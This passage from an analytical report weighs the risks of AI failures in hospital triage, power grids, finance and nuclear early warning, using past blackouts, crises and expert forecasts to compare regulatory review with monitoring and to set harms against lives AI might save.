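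The cost of slow approval can be large. Suppose every update to the triage software used by the 500 hospitals either lowers or raises the share of critical patients missed by five percentage points. A regulator takes six months to review each update and blocks all the bad ones. A good update would have prevented about 37 misses a day, so each six-month delay leads to about 6,800 more missed patients. Whether the review is worth that depends on how long a bad update would otherwise last:

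| How hospitals would detect a bad update | Extra missed patients before they do | Share of updates that must be bad for the review to help overall |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital checks only its own data | About 10,500 | More than 39% |
| All 500 pool their data | About 550 | More than 93% |

For triage, a duty to pool data and report a worsening trend therefore looks better than a long review of every update. It would also give regulators the evidence they need to approve later updates faster. But the calculation favors monitoring by assuming that the harm is steady and that hospitals can undo an update as soon as they detect the harm. Monitoring wouldn't help much with a model that works well until a pandemic and then fails.

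Grid control is different because the first clear evidence of a fault could be a blackout. A utility can usually keep its conventional software while a regulator examines a learned controller, so a year's delay would cost some money and reduce efficiency but probably cause few deaths. Advance approval is much easier to justify for grids, even if it blocks some controllers that would have worked well. Nuclear early warning needs even more caution, but governments have made only broad promises of human control, and no outside regulator could check whether they keep them.

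## How much harm could result, and how likely is it?

An AI failure in hospitals or on a power grid could plausibly kill thousands of people, and a nuclear war that began with a false warning could kill billions. A financial crisis would put millions of people out of work, but researchers disagree about whether it would raise or lower the number of deaths. The likelihood is much harder to estimate than the harm, because nobody has measured how often AI fails badly in any of these sectors.

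### How many people blackouts kill

None of the blackouts in this comparison involved AI. The Texas power failures of February 2021 show how deadly a long blackout can be in cold weather. The Texas Tribune (2021) reports a survey in which almost 70% of people on the state's main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state's final count was 246 deaths, close to two-thirds from hypothermia, according to Svitek (2022).

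That count includes only deaths that officials linked to the freeze. If someone died after their breathing machine lost power, a coroner might record only a heart attack. Researchers try to include such cases by estimating excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in a normal period. KUT's *Texas Winter Storm Death Toll Could Be Much Higher* (2021) cites a BuzzFeed News estimate of 702 excess deaths in one week, with a range of 426 to 978. The researcher Ariel Karlinsky put the toll at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

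Karlinsky blames the blackout more than the cold, because neighbouring states also had bad weather but kept their power and had no such rise in deaths. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* supports this with a comparison within Texas, where nursing homes that lost power or water had higher death rates than would otherwise have been expected.

Shorter blackouts in mild or warm weather have killed fewer people. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25%. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the April 2025 blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear excess in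 Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but with a range that included zero.

The Texas figures allow a rough estimate for a larger disaster. About 18 million of the 26 million people served by the main Texas grid lost power, so 814 deaths is about 45 per million people affected. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people in similar cold would kill about 4,500. If it lasted a week instead of 42 hours and deaths rose in proportion, it would kill about 18,000. Deaths could rise faster as generators ran out of fuel, or more slowly if people reached heated shelters.

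Hospitals have had no comparable disaster from which to estimate the harm, partly because the deaths would be so hard to notice. In 2018, England's health secretary announced that a computer error dating from 2009 had left about 450,000 women without an invitation to their final breast screening, and that it might have shortened 135 to 270 lives. AI played no part, and officials later cut the estimate sharply. An independent review put more blame on confusion over the programme's age limits than on software, but the problem had still gone unrecognised for years. In the invented triage example, a bad update at 500 hospitals caused about 680 deaths a year, so a similar error could kill thousands over several years.

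### Do financial crises kill people?

The largest recent US study, *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025), found that the recession after the 2008 crisis saved lives. It compared parts of the United States where unemployment rose a lot with parts where it rose less, and estimated that a rise as large as the national one lowered the annual death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years. About 2.4 million Americans were dying each year at the time, so this implies roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year. Cleaner air seems to explain at least a fifth of the fall. About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 or over, few of whom had lost jobs.

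Because the method compares places with each other, it can't detect harm that affected the whole country, such as stress from the stock market collapse. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite research covering almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which found lower death rates in small recessions and higher death rates in large ones. A crisis worse than 2008 might therefore raise death rates instead of lowering them.

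Studies also disagree about whether the 2008 recession increased suicides. *Impact of 2008 global economic crisis on suicide* (Chang, Stuckler and colleagues, 2013) estimated that 54 countries had 4,884 more suicides in 2009 than earlier trends predicted. Finkelstein and colleagues found that suicides fell in the harder-hit parts of the United States. *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States* reports that later US analyses, which accounted for existing trends, found little connection between suicides and the recession.

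Deaths are a poor measure of the harm from a financial crisis. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 million more people were unemployed worldwide in 2009 than in 2007. Even if total deaths fell, most of those people were worse off.

### Why nuclear war is on a different scale

In the highest estimates for a nuclear war, most deaths would come from hunger, often in countries that no bomb had hit. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

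The 5 billion figure assumes that 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere and that countries stop trading food. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists quantities that researchers have to guess, including how many cities would be targets, how much smoke the fires would produce and how much soot would stay in the atmosphere. If each of those three guesses could be wrong by a factor of two, the soot estimate could be wrong by a factor of eight. A competing model by Reisner and colleagues predicts less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) concludes that the uncertainties compound at each step and rule out precise estimates.

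Five billion deaths is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. A war that began with a false alarm might also stop after a few weapons. But in a large exchange, blast, fire and radiation alone could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, far more than a failure in any of the other three sectors could.

| Sector | A past event without AI | Plausible harm from an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
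| Hospitals | Missed breast screening in England, with a disputed toll | Hundreds to thousands of deaths, spread over many hospitals |
| Power grids | Roughly 700–800 excess deaths in Texas | Thousands of deaths, or perhaps tens of thousands in a week-long winter blackout |
| Finance | 34 million more people unemployed by 2009 | Millions of lost jobs, with a disputed effect on deaths |
| Nuclear early warning | None | Millions to billions of deaths |

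### What a $100 billion blackout would take

The most useful estimate for an extreme grid failure comes from a study of deliberate attacks. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

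Power outages can be compared in person-hours, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they go without it. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Russian military hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians for several hours in 2015.

| Event | People | Duration | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (attack) | 200,000 | About 6 hours (assumed) | 1.2 million |
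| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | 55 million | About 10 hours | 550 million |
| The $100 billion scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 16.8 billion |

By this measure, accidents have done hundreds of times more damage than attacks. GovAI finds that the main obstacle for attackers is coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Accidents need no coordination, because a shared weakness can disconnect hundreds of generators at once, as it did in Spain.

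A blackout is less likely to last a week if it starts by accident. Attackers could try to destroy equipment or keep interfering with the restart, but after an accidental cascade everyone is trying to restore power and most of the equipment still works. To cause $100 billion of damage, an AI error would probably have to damage many large transformers or coincide with a disaster such as the Texas freeze. A loss of $10 billion is more realistic. GovAI considers attacks of that size qualitatively easier than $100 billion ones, and at the same cost per person-hour, an accidental blackout about three times as large as the one in Spain and Portugal would cause that much damage.

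The cost per person-hour is very uncertain. Insurance Journal describes a scenario by Lloyd's of London and Cambridge researchers in which an attack leaves 93 million Americans without power and costs up to $1 trillion. That is ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments add no further safeguards.

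We can learn little from those numbers about infrastructure failures. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. If each death counted as a loss of $10 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. The categories also mix accidents with deliberate misuse, and none of the headline figures is for a failure in a hospital or a grid. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

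The consultancy Gartner's press release *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) makes a more specific forecast, that this shutdown will happen by 2028. It gives no probability or method, and it doesn't define how large or long the shutdown would have to be. Its main example assumes that power networks already rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but AI on transmission grids mostly advises people.

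The trade publication CybersecAsia reports that critics say vendors can easily amplify forecasts in their marketing when the method isn't transparent, and that Gartner's forecast distracts from ordinary problems such as software accounts with too many permissions. CybersecAsia doesn't name the critics, and the people it quotes run security companies with their own products to sell. The criticism of the method is still right, because although an engineer's mistake in configuring AI could cause a serious outage, Gartner has published no evidence that one will happen by 2028.

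### Why a clean record is weak evidence

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that an AI error has by itself caused a disaster in any of the four sectors. The known failures of AI agents on live systems did limited damage. The strike on the school in Minab is the most serious possible exception, but AI's role in it is still disputed.

The public record covers dramatic failures better than quiet ones. The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, relies largely on press reports, so it is more likely to include a driverless car that blocks a junction than a triage model that misses one extra patient every 13 days at each hospital.

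Even a complete record would cover too few years to show that the risk is low. If AI had been in important roles for five years without a catastrophe, we could rule out only a risk above about 45% a year, at 95% confidence. With a true risk of 2% a year, there would be a 90% chance of five years without a catastrophe.

Past experience is also less useful for estimating risk when use is growing quickly. Suppose ten utilities let AI control equipment without approval in the first year, and the number doubles every year. After five years, there would be 310 utility-years of experience. The sixth year alone would add 320, more than the first five combined. If the newer systems also had more authority, past experience would be even less useful.

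### Must complex systems have accidents?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely become disasters. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and cause a disaster.

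Perrow thought extra safeguards could make this worse by adding parts and interactions. He also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems, because tight coupling requires strict central procedures while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage both. On US aircraft carriers, officers normally give orders by rank, but during busy flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check each other's work and earn praise for reporting their own mistakes. The researchers called such groups high-reliability organisations.

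The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow said that accidents were inevitable but not how often they would happen, so a system that fails once in ten years and one that fails once in 10,000 both fit his theory. His theory is therefore hard to disprove and of little use for estimating risk. The Berkeley research started with organisations that already had good records, so it can't show that their habits produced those records or that a small water company could copy those habits.

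In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in a system with an excellent reputation, some of them caused by the safeguards. In 1968, for example, a nuclear-armed bomber crashed in Greenland a few miles from the early-warning radar it was monitoring. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack on the radar.

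Sagan's evidence supports Perrow, but airlines' safety record favours the other side. Flying is complex and often tightly coupled, yet the risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen more than tenfold since Perrow wrote. Airlines achieved this with constant practice, shared reports of near misses and equipment that changes fairly slowly. AI could weaken all three if it takes over the routine work that gives staff practice, and if vendors keep faults secret and retrain their models every few months.

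### Will safeguards keep up with adoption?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Better models can appear within months, but organisations need years to redesign their work around them, just as factories took decades to make good use of electric motors. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because companies fear the consequences and regulators intervene. They also expect familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, to keep people in control.

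AI could still cause harm under this view. The Federation of American Scientists lists brittle deployment and automation bias among the main risks that follow from it. The federation contrasts this view with the view that AI may become far more autonomous and escape human control.

People who expect AI adoption to move faster than safeguards usually point to incentives. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while everyone benefits. A utility or hospital could face similar pressure if its rivals were cutting costs with AI.

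The evidence from 2026 supports each side in some areas. Utilities rarely let machine-learning systems control transmission grids, and very few British financial firms let AI agents act with little human involvement. But ChatGPT Health gained tens of millions of users within weeks, and Virginia's data centres joined the grid before any binding rule required them to stay connected during faults. Adoption seems slow when the organisation using the AI would bear the losses from a disaster, and fast when individuals can adopt it themselves or the losses would fall on others.

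Institutions also tend to adapt after an accident. Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in 2005, two years after the north-eastern blackout, and US exchanges tightened their trading halts after the 2010 flash crash. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the long run even if each sector has one serious disaster first. One such disaster would be tolerable with trading software but not with nuclear warning.

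### The harm that AI prevents

A fair estimate also has to count the deaths AI prevents, because the people and older software it replaces make mistakes too. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the share of critical-care patients whom triage missed fell by 4.3 percentage points after emergency departments introduced AI advice. The following estimate assumes that AI caused the whole improvement and that every US emergency department achieved it. If 1% of the country's 145 million annual visits involved a critically ill patient, staff would miss about 62,000 fewer of these patients a year. If one in 20 of those 62,000 would otherwise have died from the delay, AI would save about 3,100 lives a year, nearly four times the highest Texas estimate.

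Under those generous assumptions, keeping AI out of triage to avoid a rare disaster could cause more deaths than the disaster would. Withholding a tool that warns grid operators about rising voltage may also cause more deaths than it prevents, since the worst blackouts so far happened without one.

If AI in nuclear early warning raised the chance of a full US-Russian war by one in a million per year, and such a war killed 5 billion people, it would add 5,000 expected deaths a year, more than better triage would save. If it instead lowered the chance by that much by catching false alarms, it would prevent as many. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a good safety record in hospitals or on power grids can't show whether AI makes nuclear warning safer.
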